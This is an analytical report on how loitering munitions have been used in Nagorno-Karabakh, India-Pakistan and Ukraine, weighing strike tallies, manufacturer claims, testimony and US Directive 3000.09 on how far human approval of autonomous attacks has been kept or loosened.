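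If Postma's account is literally true, the Harop homed on the signal by itself and the attack may have been an autonomous engagement. But the bait would have worked just as well for a camera-guided Harop. Other equipment could have located the radar once it began transmitting, and an operator could then have sent a waiting Harop there and picked out the antenna on the screen. This version is more likely because IAI lists only a camera on the Harop, and Postma may have shortened the story, but neither version can be confirmed from the published accounts.

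The bait reduced the need to search, however the Harop found the radar, because Azerbaijan could provoke the radar into transmitting at a time and place it had prepared for. The method also removed any doubt about what the radar was for, since a radar that guides missiles at an aircraft has a military purpose.

### From radars to soldiers and supply lines

Azerbaijan's loitering munitions reportedly attacked mainly radars and missile launchers at first. Later in the war, they appear to have struck artillery positions, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas.

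The sequence has a more ordinary military explanation. According to Brookings, destroying the air defences allowed Azerbaijan to attack tanks and other heavy equipment with little danger to its own aircraft. Most air campaigns follow that order, and a planner who intended from the first day to hit artillery and supply lines would still have started with the radars.

It is also unclear whether the same weapons carried out both the attacks on radars and the later attacks on soldiers. Researchers counted Armenia's losses from photographs and videos, and as Bode and Watts point out, these records do not show which loitering munition caused a particular loss. Harops made up only about a fifth of Azerbaijan's estimated stock. The Orbiter 1K's maker advertises it for use against "soft-shell and human targets", so it may have carried out the later attacks. Wreckage confirms that both smaller types,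 the Orbiter 1K and the SkyStriker, were present. An Orbiter 1K apparently came down in Nagorno-Karabakh, and the open-source analysts at Oryx counted three SkyStrikers that had crashed and been captured. Azerbaijan's defence ministry also published strike videos every day and could choose when to release footage of burning radars or of trucks.

If Harops did take part in the later attacks, Azerbaijan used them against more kinds of target in November than in September. This is widening in the sense used here, measured against Azerbaijan's own practice a few weeks earlier, though the 2016 attack on a bus suggests that it had never kept the Harop strictly for air defences. The wider use stayed within the weapon's stated purpose. It also does not show that anyone loaded new target profiles into the software, because an operator watching the camera picture can attack a howitzer one day and a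 fuel truck the next without any change to the weapon.

The wider choice of targets is therefore compatible with unchanged human approval, and is even slight evidence against autonomous attack. An operator with a good camera can find artillery, trucks and groups of soldiers, but software that could do so reliably would have been remarkable in 2020. An Elbit official had described choosing a target for the SkyStriker as "really just dragging an icon on the screen". A human still approves the target, but the approval may be very quick, and no published record shows how long Azerbaijani operators looked at a target before selecting it.

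The sizes of the search areas are also unknown. A Harop with a range of 200 km could reach all of Nagorno-Karabakh from Azerbaijani territory, so its range did not meaningfully restrict where its crews searched. The fighting extended into populated areas, but Bode and Watts could not establish whether loitering munitions were used there.

### India's Harops over Pakistan, May 2025

India used Harops against Pakistan in May 2025. Both governments made claims about the targets, locations and losses, and both had reasons to present their own side favourably.

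Wreckage in a city can confirm that a Harop flew over it, but not that the crew aimed at anything there. The Harop may have crashed there after gunners shot it down or after it went off course because of jamming.

Claims about losses are even harder to check, because the wreckage can look much the same whether the weapon hit its target, missed or was shot down by gunfire. Both countries also had reason to report in their own favour, Pakistan by counting every wreck as an interception and India by mentioning only the hits.

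India's use of the Harop does not by itself show whether India kept or widened any limit. The target class, the search areas crews set, how long the weapons circled and the approval for each dive must all be treated as unknown.

Location matters most in judging the danger. Air-defence units often protect cities and bases, so an attacker who targets only radars and other military objects can still send explosive aircraft over large numbers of people. Any munition shot down there lands at a point that neither its operator nor the gunner chose.

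## Strike records from the war in Ukraine

Russian forces have used the Lancet in Ukraine since the summer of 2022, and Russian channels have published thousands of videos of its attacks. No comparable public record exists for the Kub, a munition from the same maker, or for the American Switchblades that Ukraine received. The Lancet videos usually show what the weapon hit, but seldom who found the target or how long the weapon searched for it.

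### Counting strikes from video

Most published totals of Lancet attacks come from LostArmour, a pro-Russian website whose users collect videos of them, as Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Strikes May Have Hindered Lancet Drone Production* explains. Oryx (2022) kept a separate list until early March 2023, with a picture for each vehicle or gun. Both could count only attacks that somebody had filmed and posted.

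Totals also depend on the rules for including a video. By 28 May 2024, the independent researcher Naalsio had attributed at least 16 Ukrainian equipment losses to Lancets on the Kharkiv front, where Russia had begun an offensive on 10 May. Conflict Intelligence Team's *Restrictions on the use of Western weaponry on Russian soil* (2024) adds 15 videos that the team could place on the same front, for a total of 31. According to *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, a study by Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026) for the British think tank RUSI, LostArmour listed 108 Lancet strikes in the Kharkiv region in all of May. The longer period explains some of the gap, but LostArmour's rules are probably also looser, since Naalsio counted only damaged or destroyed equipment and the team added only videos whose location it could identify.

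Russian soldiers and their supporters choose which videos to release, and they have good reason to prefer hits. According to Oryx, in the first months they also posted misses and even strikes on obvious decoys, but outsiders don't know how many misses they held back. If Lancets hit half the time, for example, and Russian channels published nine in ten hits but only three in ten misses, the published hit rate would be 75 per cent. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans report that crews in 2024 typically launched one munition after another until one struck. A channel that released only the last video of each series would hide all the earlier failures.

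Videos can also make a hit look more damaging than it was. RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine* reports that a Ukrainian officer had seen his gun "destroyed" several times online while it still worked. A tally may therefore list the same gun more than once.

These problems also affect research that uses the footage. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) estimates that a high-end loitering munition has about an 80 per cent chance of disabling an armoured vehicle against a weak opponent and a 47 per cent chance against a well-equipped one. The paper describes its inputs, which come mostly from open sources such as combat footage, as informed estimates rather than measurements.

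Harm to civilians hardly appears in these counts. Oryx left out all hits on buildings and infantry. It did list a Lada and two SUVs as Ukrainian equipment, which may well be right, since Ukrainian soldiers often drive civilian cars. But a Russian channel that posted a strike on a family's car would be unlikely to say the car was civilian. Reports of these weapons landing in cities come mainly from Ukraine, which has an incentive to publicize civilian harm.

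### What Lancets hit

The table compares Oryx's list with two later totals. LostArmour's figures for January 2025 come from www1.ru's *Lancet kamikaze drones successfully hit targets in 77% of cases* (2025). The last column comes from Zala's *From artillery to the navy*, which Defense Mirror's *Lancet Loitering Munitions Linked to More Than 4,000 Uses in Ukraine Conflict* dates to November 2025. Oryx's figures include ten attacks by Kubs.

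| Target | Oryx, hits to March 2023 | Oryx, misses | LostArmour, January 2025 | Zala, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed guns and mortars | 24 | 10 | 760 | over 1,070 |
| Self-propelled guns | 25 | 4 | 517 | over 600 |
| Rocket launchers | 4 | 4 | – | over 80 |
| Tanks | 11 | 4 | – | over 500 |
| Other armoured vehicles | 8 | 7 | – | over 400 |
| Air-defence missile systems | 8 | 3 | – | over 80 |
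| Radars, command posts, communications | 14 | 6 | – | over 200 |
| Ships and boats | 3 | 0 | – | patrol ships, landing craft, over 10 uncrewed boats |
| Aircraft | 0 | 0 | – | 7 |
| Trucks, cars and others | 16 | 3 | – | – |
| All | 113 | 41 | 2,806 | over 4,000 |

Artillery's share of recorded strikes has stayed steady. Guns, mortars and rocket launchers make up 46 per cent of Oryx's 154 attacks, and guns alone make up 46 per cent of LostArmour's total almost two years later. The share in Zala's figures is about 44 per cent. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans seem to put the share for 2024 much higher, with some 1,300 artillery targets in just over 1,800 strikes. But 1,300 is close to LostArmour's artillery total for the whole war, so it probably includes earlier years.

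The share of attacks on air defences, radars and communications falls from 20 per cent in Oryx's list to about 7 per cent in Zala's. Ukraine may have moved this equipment further back or protected it better. Early publicity may also have favoured strikes on such valuable targets.

The number of published attacks grew quickly at first. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans give 777 for 2023 and 898 for 2022 and 2023 together, which leaves 121 for 2022. The dates in Zala's *2,000 Lancets have been used by the Russian Army* imply about 230 a month between late April and the end of June 2024. Army Recognition's *Russia Launches Over 2800 Lancet Drones Targeting Ukrainian Artillery* puts the peak at 303 in May. The average fell to about 120 a month from July 2024 to November 2025.

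That fall could be due to more interceptions rather than fewer launches. Ukrainska Pravda's *A scalpel against air defences* (2026) cites the Ukrainian defence-technology cluster Brave1 as saying that interceptor drones are bringing down more Lancets and more of the scout drones that work with them. A Lancet intercepted on the way to its target leaves no strike video to publish. An analyst in Forbes had earlier taken a drop in LostArmour's numbers after the summer of 2023 as a sign of production problems, but fewer launches and more interceptions would both lower the count.

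### Hits, misses and "destroyed"

LostArmour's pro-Russian tally for January 2025 lists 738 targets destroyed and 1,444 damaged, a hit rate of nearly 78 per cent. Even by this count, only 26 per cent of the recorded attacks destroyed the target. Another 417 attacks had no footage to confirm the result. The remaining 207, or 7 per cent, were presumably clear misses.

Oryx's list has 110 hits and 33 misses for Lancets alone, a hit rate of 77 per cent. This is close to LostArmour's rate, but the agreement does not confirm the true rate, because both tallies depend on the same kind of video. Clear misses were much more common in Oryx's list, at 23 per cent, than in LostArmour's. Either the weapon and its crews improved, or Russian channels became more careful about what they posted.

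Zala claims more than the videos show. www1.ru's *Threat to Abrams, Leopard 2A4 and Krab* (2025) reports the company's claim that Lancets destroyed more than 200 pieces of equipment in the first ten weeks of 2025, though the word in the headline is "hit". In November Zala cited public data to claim over 1,070 destroyed towed howitzers. Ten months earlier, LostArmour had counted only 738 destroyed targets of all kinds. Zala seems to count every target a Lancet hits as destroyed.

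### New and moving targets

By March 2023 Lancets had struck guns, radars, cars, a gunboat and a patrol boat. Strikes on aircraft followed in September, when a Lancet damaged a MiG-29 fighter at an airfield near Kryvyi Rih. Kyiv Post's *What is the Lancet?* describes a video of another hitting an Su-25 at a base in the same area in October. Zala's list adds uncrewed boats in 2025. *Ukraine's Barracuda USVs Survive Lancet Attack to Launch FPV Drone Strike* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that Russian crews used four Lancets against one Ukrainian drone boat during a raid near Zaliznyi Port in July 2026.

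Bode and Watts conclude that armed forces appear to have used loitering munitions against a wider variety of military objects over time, and against people. The Lancet record supports the first claim, because it includes parked aircraft and uncrewed boats, which were not among the targets in the earliest published strikes. It provides little evidence for the second, because it lists damaged equipment and omits soldiers on foot. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe how Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, hunts Ukrainian drone crews, but Rubicon flies several kinds of drone, and the share of these attacks carried out with Lancets is unknown.

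Moving targets were difficult to hit at first. Oryx wrote that Zala had not designed the Lancet or the Kub for them, and that a vehicle was much harder to hit if it drove off after a scout had found it. During Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, however, gun crews that relocated after firing risked a Lancet attack on the road. In May 2024, Lancets caught reinforcements for the Kharkiv front in the open, with some vehicles still on their transporters.

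Better software probably contributed, since Kaushal and Cranny-Evans report automated terminal guidance on Russian drones by the end of 2023. The number of drones probably contributed too, because a crew with several Lancets can keep trying. A Ukrainian artillery officer near Kharkiv described such attacks: "One comes, then a second one comes, 10 minutes later a third one comes". None of the main tallies separates moving targets from parked ones, so it is impossible to tell how far the balance between them has shifted.

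### Strikes beyond 40 kilometres

Zala advertised a range of 40 km for the Lancet-3. Loitering munitions belong to the tactical zone in the scheme of Russian battlefield zones that Kaushal and Cranny-Evans reproduce, and that zone also reaches 40 km behind the enemy's front line. The MiG-29 was more than 65 km from the nearest Russian positions, so by the autumn of 2023 crews were striking well beyond both the advertised range and the zone that doctrine had assigned to the weapon.

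They could do so because the weapon had changed. Ukrainska Pravda reports that the version introduced in 2023 had better batteries, antennas and communications, and that with relay drones it can now fly 100 km and sometimes further. The airfield strikes show that crews used the extra range.

Such strikes seem to be the exception. Even in May 2024, a record month for Lancet use, the deepest strike hit near Kharkiv airport, about 50 km from the most forward area from which Russian forces could attack, according to Shephard Media's *Russia reaches new monthly record for Lancet use in Ukraine*. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans write that crews usually attacked from less than the weapon's maximum range of 70 km. They give no distribution of distances, and the deepest strikes attract the most attention.

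A deep strike also leaves little time to search, so someone must have known about the parked aircraft before the Lancets took off. At the Lancet-3's top speed of 110 km/h, flying 65 km takes about 35 of its 40 minutes of endurance, and the crew has to launch from some way behind the front, which adds to the distance. A flight of 100 km would take 55 minutes, longer than the 50 that Zala advertises for its newest export version, so Russia's own version presumably stays up longer.

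### Scout drones and the Lancet's own search

Russian Lancet crews usually find the target with a separate reconnaissance drone, most often Zala's Z-16, which can stay up for four hours and has a range of more than 75 km. The Z-16's operator searches for a target, keeps it in view until the Lancet arrives, relays the Lancet's radio signal, watches the strike and orders another if the first fails. British military intelligence also reported that scout drones often spot targets for Lancets, according to Ukrinform's *Russia uses Lancets to attack priority targets*.

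None of these accounts gives a percentage, but LostArmour's figures offer a weak clue. Of the attacks it recorded, 85 per cent had a confirmed result. A munition's own camera stops at impact, so confirming the damage normally takes a second camera, and another aircraft was probably watching most of these attacks. But that aircraft had not necessarily found the target, and crews may be more likely to publish attacks they filmed from a second angle.

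If the scout gives a position accurate to 500 metres, the Lancet's operator has to search less than one square kilometre, compared with about 27 in the hypothetical ten-minute search calculated earlier. If the scout keeps the target in view, the operator may not have to search at all. The Conflict Intelligence Team explained that on the Kharkiv front in May 2024, Russian crews could watch most of the few roads continuously and launch from just across the border when a vehicle appeared.

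The crew as a whole still searches widely, because the scout drone can look for a target for hours. A strict limit on the Lancet's search area would barely restrict where its crew searches. An assessment of human control has to include the scout drone's operator, who may have watched the target for much longer than the person flying the munition.

Operators sometimes search for targets with the Lancet alone. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans saw this in published videos, and RUSI describes operators flying the weapon manually to look for individual targets. According to Kyiv Post, this saves the time needed to launch another drone. The Lancet's own loiter time and search area matter most in these cases, but the tallies do not list such cases separately.

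### The Kub and the Kyiv crash

Zala describes two ways of aiming the Kub, according to The Aviationist (2022). The crew enters the target's coordinates manually, or the coordinates come from "an image from a target guidance payload". Army Technology lists the same two modes. The second mode could mean that the drone compares its camera view with a stored picture, or that a camera supplies the target's position. Under either reading, a person has probably picked a particular object. But if the crew loads a picture of a type of vehicle, the picture is a target profile, and an attack without further approval would be an autonomous engagement.

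Oryx attributes three hits and seven misses to the Kub, a poor combat record. Other Kub strikes may have gone unrecorded because it lacks the camera guidance that lets Lancets film their own attacks.

On 12 March 2022 a Kub came down in the Podil district of central Kyiv. Ukraine Weapons Tracker, an online group quoted by The Aviationist, wrote that it had not exploded and that a malfunction or Ukrainian jamming might have brought it down. The National (2022) reported that it landed on a house. Militarnyi's *A russian kamikaze drone was shot down in Kyiv* (2022), citing a Ukrainian journalist, reported that defenders had shot it down at the site of an explosion that set fire to a bank building. It also mentions an explosive device inside the drone. If that was the warhead, something else must have caused the explosion.

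Analysts told The National that they could not rule out an attempt to kill President Volodymyr Zelensky, since the Kub is meant for fixed targets. No published source shows where the crew had sent it, and they would only have needed to enter a building's position to attack it in the city.

A later Kub may have had an extra sensor. In March 2025 a Ukrainian interceptor filmed one with a black device on its nose, which analysts thought might be a camera, according to UNITED24 Media.

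### Switchblades and Ukraine's own munitions

Ukraine received Switchblade 300s and 600s as aid early in the full-scale war. Ukrainska Pravda reports that they went to special operations forces, military intelligence and the security service. Users found the 300's warhead too small and its manoeuvrability poor, and supplies were limited. There seems to be no public tally of either model's targets or results, possibly because secretive units publish less. Operators also use the 300 against people and light vehicles, and those strikes leave fewer identifiable wrecks than strikes on howitzers.

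Public information on jamming is equally limited. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* mentions "performance issues for Western systems" in Ukraine without naming a weapon or a cause. RUSI reports that electronic warfare "degrades Lancet considerably", and the Switchblade also needs a radio link, so jamming very probably affected it too. Public sources don't show how many munitions failed because of jamming or what they did after losing the link.

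Ukraine now makes its own equivalents of the Lancet, such as the Bulava and the RAM-2X. According to Ukrainska Pravda, their crews mainly attack air defences, rocket launchers and self-propelled guns, and sometimes fuel lorries and antennas. Older versions reached up to 50 km, but one regiment has since hit a Buk air-defence system more than 120 km from the front line. The 423rd Unmanned Systems Battalion reports that its crews choose backup targets and set the flight duration before launch. This is a rare public sign that users set mission limits, though the battalion did not publish the limits.

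Ukraine's use of the Hornet loitering munition is even less well documented. In the three months to early September 2026, Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). That is more than twice the number of Lancet attacks Zala counted in over three years. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 km and an AI-enabled optical system that can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. The total is not broken down by target or mode, so it does not show how many of the 10,000 used that capability.

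### New uses that need no new software

Most of the changes in Lancet strikes can be explained without new target recognition. An operator with live video can choose a new kind of target, as with Azerbaijan's Harops. Better batteries and relay drones account for the longer distances. Terminal guidance probably helps against moving vehicles, but it is not used to select them. Zala's IRRA system, which marks objects for the operator to confirm, might change which targets crews notice, but the tallies do not show whether crews were using it.

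Operators can also reach populated places. UNN's *Lancet (loitering munition)* includes a preliminary report of a hit on an industrial facility in the city of Sumy. A factory does not move, so a crew could attack it using a map. Army Recognition again describes the Lancet as able to search autonomously, but gives no source or example.

A Lancet found in central Kyiv on 16 March 2026 is the most suggestive case for widening by software. Ukrainian military intelligence identified the remains and thought Russia might have upgraded the weapon, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026). NV's *Ukraine’s intelligence reports major upgrades to Russian Lancet drone* describes the drone as heavily modified and places the attack at Independence Square. According to RBC-Ukraine's account of the agency's findings, an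 operator guides the Lancet in real time, but Russia is trying to add elements of autonomous guidance.

If the Lancet flew to the square by itself and searched for a target, Russia had used it at longer range, in a new setting and with more autonomy than before. But UNITED24 Media also reports doubts from the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov. He suggested that a Shahed-type drone might have dropped the debris over the city as part of an information operation, in which case the Lancet's software played no part in getting it to the square.

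## Military rules and the testimony of operators and officials

Strike videos don't show what a crew's commander had allowed. The United States publishes more of its rules on this than most countries do. The main one is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current version took effect in January 2023. It covers the design, testing, purchase and use of weapons with autonomous functions, but not munitions that an operator steers by hand all the way to the target, for instance by wire.

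### Time and area in Directive 3000.09

One paragraph bears directly on search areas and loiter times. It requires testing, training and doctrine to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and a geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

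Suppose a commander sends a munition to search a valley for 20 minutes. On a natural reading, it may not attack something it finds in the 25th minute or follow a lorry into the next valley unless an operator agrees. Asking the operator requires a working radio link, so if jamming has cut the link, the weapon has to stop. An original Harpy, which has no link, could comply only by destroying itself when its time ran out.

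The Department of Defense added the limit on area to its directive in 2023. The 2012 version mentioned only a timeframe. Scharre (2023), a former Pentagon official who helped draft the 2012 version, notes that the new text also allows for other environmental and operational limits. But it is less strict about the measures, which in 2012 had to "ensure" that weapons behaved as required and now have to provide sufficient confidence that they will. The new wording is more realistic because no amount of testing could ensure this, though someone still has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

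The directive gives no figure in minutes or square kilometres. A commander who intends a weapon to search a whole province for nine hours meets the terms of this paragraph of the directive if the weapon stays in the province and stops after nine hours. Only the law of war and the rules of engagement restrict what the commander may order, and armies seldom publish their rules of engagement.

The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. The quoted phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

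Even Pentagon officials have misread US policy on autonomous weapons. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then head of requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong". An official who believes that human approval is compulsory will probably buy and run weapons accordingly, so practice can be stricter than the written rule.

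The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril may be another case. According to Just Security, they can carry out a whole mission while an operator only supervises, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator made the final decision to attack. He had a reason to reassure the public, but he was also playing down what his product could do, which sellers don't usually do.

### Who can change a limit

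The directive divides the power to change a weapon's limits between the people who run a mission and the officials who approve the design.

| Change | Who decides under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| A larger area or longer time on one mission | Commander and operator, within the law and the rules of engagement |
| An autonomous mode for a weapon that used to wait for an operator | Three senior officials, before development and again before fielding |
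| New targets or surroundings for an autonomous weapon, outside its earlier approval | Three senior officials, again at both stages |
| New targets for a weapon whose operator selects every target | Ordinary purchasing and command channels |

The senior officials are the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and another under secretary, who differs between the two stages. They must also approve weapons that have both kinds of mode. If AeroVironment sold the US Army a Switchblade with software that let it attack without an operator's approval, the army would need these officials' approval to field it, even if soldiers promised to use only the older mode.

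An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review only if a change makes it differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. The directive lists algorithms among the things that can change, so an overnight update of the kind Scaleout advertises might qualify. But waiting for two senior reviews would remove the speed that makes such updates attractive, so officials would have a motive to call each update minor. Many small updates could then add up to a target profile that no senior official had examined.

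The directive also allows waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit their use and to make its reviews transparent. Congress has since required the secretary of defense to tell the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. This partly addresses the group's concerns, though the public might still not learn of a waiver.

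The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon offers a less visible way to loosen the approval requirement. The operator of such a weapon may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, and the Pentagon's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a swarm at such a formation 20 minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft has seen it. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation.

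Tanks moving at 30 km/h could be 10 km away in any direction after 20 minutes, somewhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. At the false-attack rate assumed in the earlier calculations, searching an area that large carries a serious risk of a wrong strike. A commander who authorised the search based on the original sighting would be extending approval to attack one formation to any tank in the area. Just Security wants the Pentagon to specify how tightly a group must be bounded, and this example is a good reason to do so.

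### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 set a deadline of 3 September for the new directive. CSIS reports that the memorandum also ordered a review every year after that. The technology changes quickly, which is an argument for yearly reviews, but they would also give the Pentagon a chance each year to change which uses are permitted. Outsiders would then have to check which edition of the directive applied on the day of a strike.

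Jack Shanahan, a retired general with long experience of such policy work, told Breaking Defense that 90 days was tight but feasible for the Pentagon's new text if the changes were modest. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* noted in early September that the 90 days were almost up. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text, so the 2023 wording may no longer apply.

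Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, was more worried about the pace. In a letter to the defence secretary, he asked what would protect American troops and allies if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed the judgement of commanders and operators (Gallego, 2026). He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether enemies might deliberately cause accidents with autonomous weapons so that allies withdraw the use of their bases and airspace (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). Gallego was an opposition politician writing a week after the memorandum, so his letter is evidence of his concerns, not of what the Pentagon had decided.

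Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would write the human-judgement standard into law. People would have to be able to supervise the weapons and to intervene or end an attack. The military would have to keep records of how each system selected its targets, and a central repository would collect reports of failures and near misses.

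Such records are missing for every war discussed so far. They would be hard to keep for loitering munitions, because the weapon destroys its own memory along with the target. It would have to transmit the record before impact, which it could not do under jamming. The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, while the office that would judge the tests faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

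### Ukrainian, Russian and Israeli rules

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) reports that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage. It also states that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Both could be true if the ministry has internal rules but no public doctrine. Internal rules are easier to change than public doctrine, and outsiders can't check when they took effect, which units they bind or who may grant exceptions.

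According to the article, the check takes place at "interception", a term more often used for drones that shoot down other aircraft. If the ministry wrote the rule for interceptors, it may apply less strictly to a munition searching for lorries than the general prohibition suggests.

The available descriptions of Russian policy come mainly from Russia's opponents. According to the Molfar study, Russia is deliberately working towards weapons that find, classify and strike targets in a set area without an operator, while "the civilised world" keeps a human in the loop. Molfar bases this on the work of Russian manufacturers and researchers, which is decent evidence of what they want to build but weak evidence of the orders a Russian crew receives. Ukraine's own record shows that the contrast is also too flattering to the rest of the world.

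Israeli manufacturers' brochures describe what a customer can do with a Harpy or a Harop. They do not set the rules for Israeli crews, which may be much tighter or looser.

Israel, Russia and Ukraine accepted guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019, as parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The principles hold that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles set no limit on search area or time, so a government could affirm them all while its crew launched a nine-hour autonomous search.

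### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The most direct testimony about a Ukrainian attack without human approval comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer. He told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut. This happened about two years before UNITED24 Media retold the story in August 2026. People programmed the drones before launch and had no contact with them afterwards. Kokhanovskyy said "there is no connection to the drone at all" and that "everything it sees will be killed." Operators later flew other drones over the site and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck.

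Kokhanovskyy works in an industry that benefits from a reputation for being first. But he also described conduct that the ministry's current rules forbid, and his wording was unsuited to publicity. The modest result of about three victims from ten drones adds some credibility, since an invented result would probably have been more impressive. UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence so far that such a weapon has killed soldiers. No public video, log or second witness supports them.

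If the account is right, the people who launched the drones limited the area and almost nothing else. "Everything it sees" is not a useful target profile. A wounded man or a medic inside the area would have been as exposed to attack as the truck. Whether the unit broke a rule depends on whether the ministry's prohibition already existed, which is unclear. The later inspection doesn't settle what the software chose, because it found only the objects hit, not the ones the drones had evaluated or missed.

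It is also uncertain whether the quadcopters count as loitering munitions. If they flew straight to the positions and dived at the first thing they recognised, they hardly waited over an area, though they would still have attacked without human approval.

### With or without a pilot

LB.ua summarises a more careful account of the Bumblebee that soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade gave in March 2026. The drone comes from Swift Beat, a company of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The soldiers say it can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. They have an interest in showing off good equipment, but they also use the drone, so they should know whether it flies when the link fails.

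"Without a pilot" could mean several things. A pilot might choose a vehicle and lose contact a second later, leaving the software to handle only terminal guidance. Or the drone might launch with a stored set of targets and choose among them. The soldiers described what the drone can do, but there is no public information on how often it flies in each mode or what permission is needed to let it choose its own target.

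Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that develops and sells drone autonomy, told LB.ua in October 2026 that the technology's development could no longer be stopped. The company could benefit if this claim persuaded buyers to order now or regulators to give up, so his forecast deserves less weight than the account from soldiers of the 423rd battalion, who described setting flight times and backup targets in advance. Their account is better evidence of limits in daily use.

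Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, falls between the two readings of the Bumblebee. Just Security writes that operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and that the quadcopters could then continue without a signal and use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. If an operator chose a row of parked aircraft and the software chose one of them, the Pentagon could call the drone semi-autonomous. Under the stricter definition used here, the attack on that aircraft was an autonomous engagement, though a very narrow one, with little room for a disastrous mistake because the targets were aircraft on a military airfield.

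Russian operators have said much less on record about approval, so the Russian testimony comes largely from makers. Zala's statement that a Lancet waits for an operator's confirmation is the clearest. The Molfar study describes an older exchange, from 2023, in which Alexei Florov, co-founder of the drone maker Albatros, told the Russian defence ministry about talks with a team under Stanislav Ashmanov on a guidance system for FPV drones. Florov was reporting to a customer, so his account is fair evidence of what the company was seeking but poor evidence of what soldiers later did with the system. Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser, is the source of the account that jammed drones search over Kyiv until their fuel runs out, and no Russian has publicly confirmed it.

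### When approval becomes a formality

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument". He thinks operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. An operator pleases everyone by correctly agreeing with the software but changes nothing by correctly disagreeing with it.

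An operator's veto has value, because correctly rejecting a target may save a busload of people. But nobody sees the deaths that a strike would have caused, so the operator gets no credit for preventing them, whereas a rocket launcher that the operator wrongly rejects may fire the next morning. Operators therefore have a lasting incentive to approve strikes.

According to the Molfar study, Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of SIPRI made a more measured version of the argument in June 2025. They argued that software that proposes targets has already made part of the selection before the operator looks. If it also works faster, the operator gets more proposals and less time for each, until approval is a formality. Molfar also cites work by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, which found that effective control depends on the interface, the operator's training, the difficulty of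 the task and the time available, as well as on having an abort button.

### Which pressures widen the limits

Jamming is the best-supported explanation. The Khartiia soldiers mention it, the Lancet's maker advertises protection against it, and investigators have recovered Russian drones with no radio to jam. People on opposite sides, with opposite interests, describe the same problem. But jamming explains some kinds of widening better than others. If a drone loses its link in the last kilometre, it needs only terminal guidance to finish an attack on a tank that an operator has chosen. An army that also lets the software choose the tank has gone further than that loss would require.

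Without a relayed link, a weapon far behind the front can hit a moving target only if it searches for the target on its own. The Harpy was developed for this reason. The evidence that the same reasoning governs Russian decisions is weaker, because it comes from the Molfar study, a Ukrainian reading of Russian research.

A shortage of operators is plausible but is the least well supported of these pressures. It appears mostly in sales material, such as WB Group's ten Warmates per operator or Anduril's "teams of low-cost autonomous systems" under one person. None of the soldiers quoted here said that a unit had stopped approving targets because it had too few people. Cheap mass production may lead to that, because a force that sends thousands of munitions a month cannot give each one a patient observer. Molfar writes that low cost and large numbers make it possible to do without mandatory human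 control.

McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, fears that such incentives will push aside human judgements about proportionate force and civilian harm. She considers a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones plausible within a few years. She bases this forecast on current production and research. The testimony so far supports a trend in that direction, but not the scale or timing she describes.

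### Which pressures keep them

The risk of friendly fire ought to be the most persuasive reason for a commander to keep the search area small or keep a person watching, since commanders may care more about their own soldiers than about a legal argument. A drone that kills everything it sees is usable only where no friendly soldier can be, so this risk alone forces crews to take one of those precautions where the two armies' positions are close together. This is mostly an inference, as Gallego raised the danger only in a question and the accounts from Ukraine describe no friendly-fire accident with an autonomous munition.

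In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on service in a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan to argue for human judgement. The obvious objection, evident from the title, is that people also shoot the wrong targets. A human veto is still worth keeping if it catches errors that the software would make, even though the person makes others.

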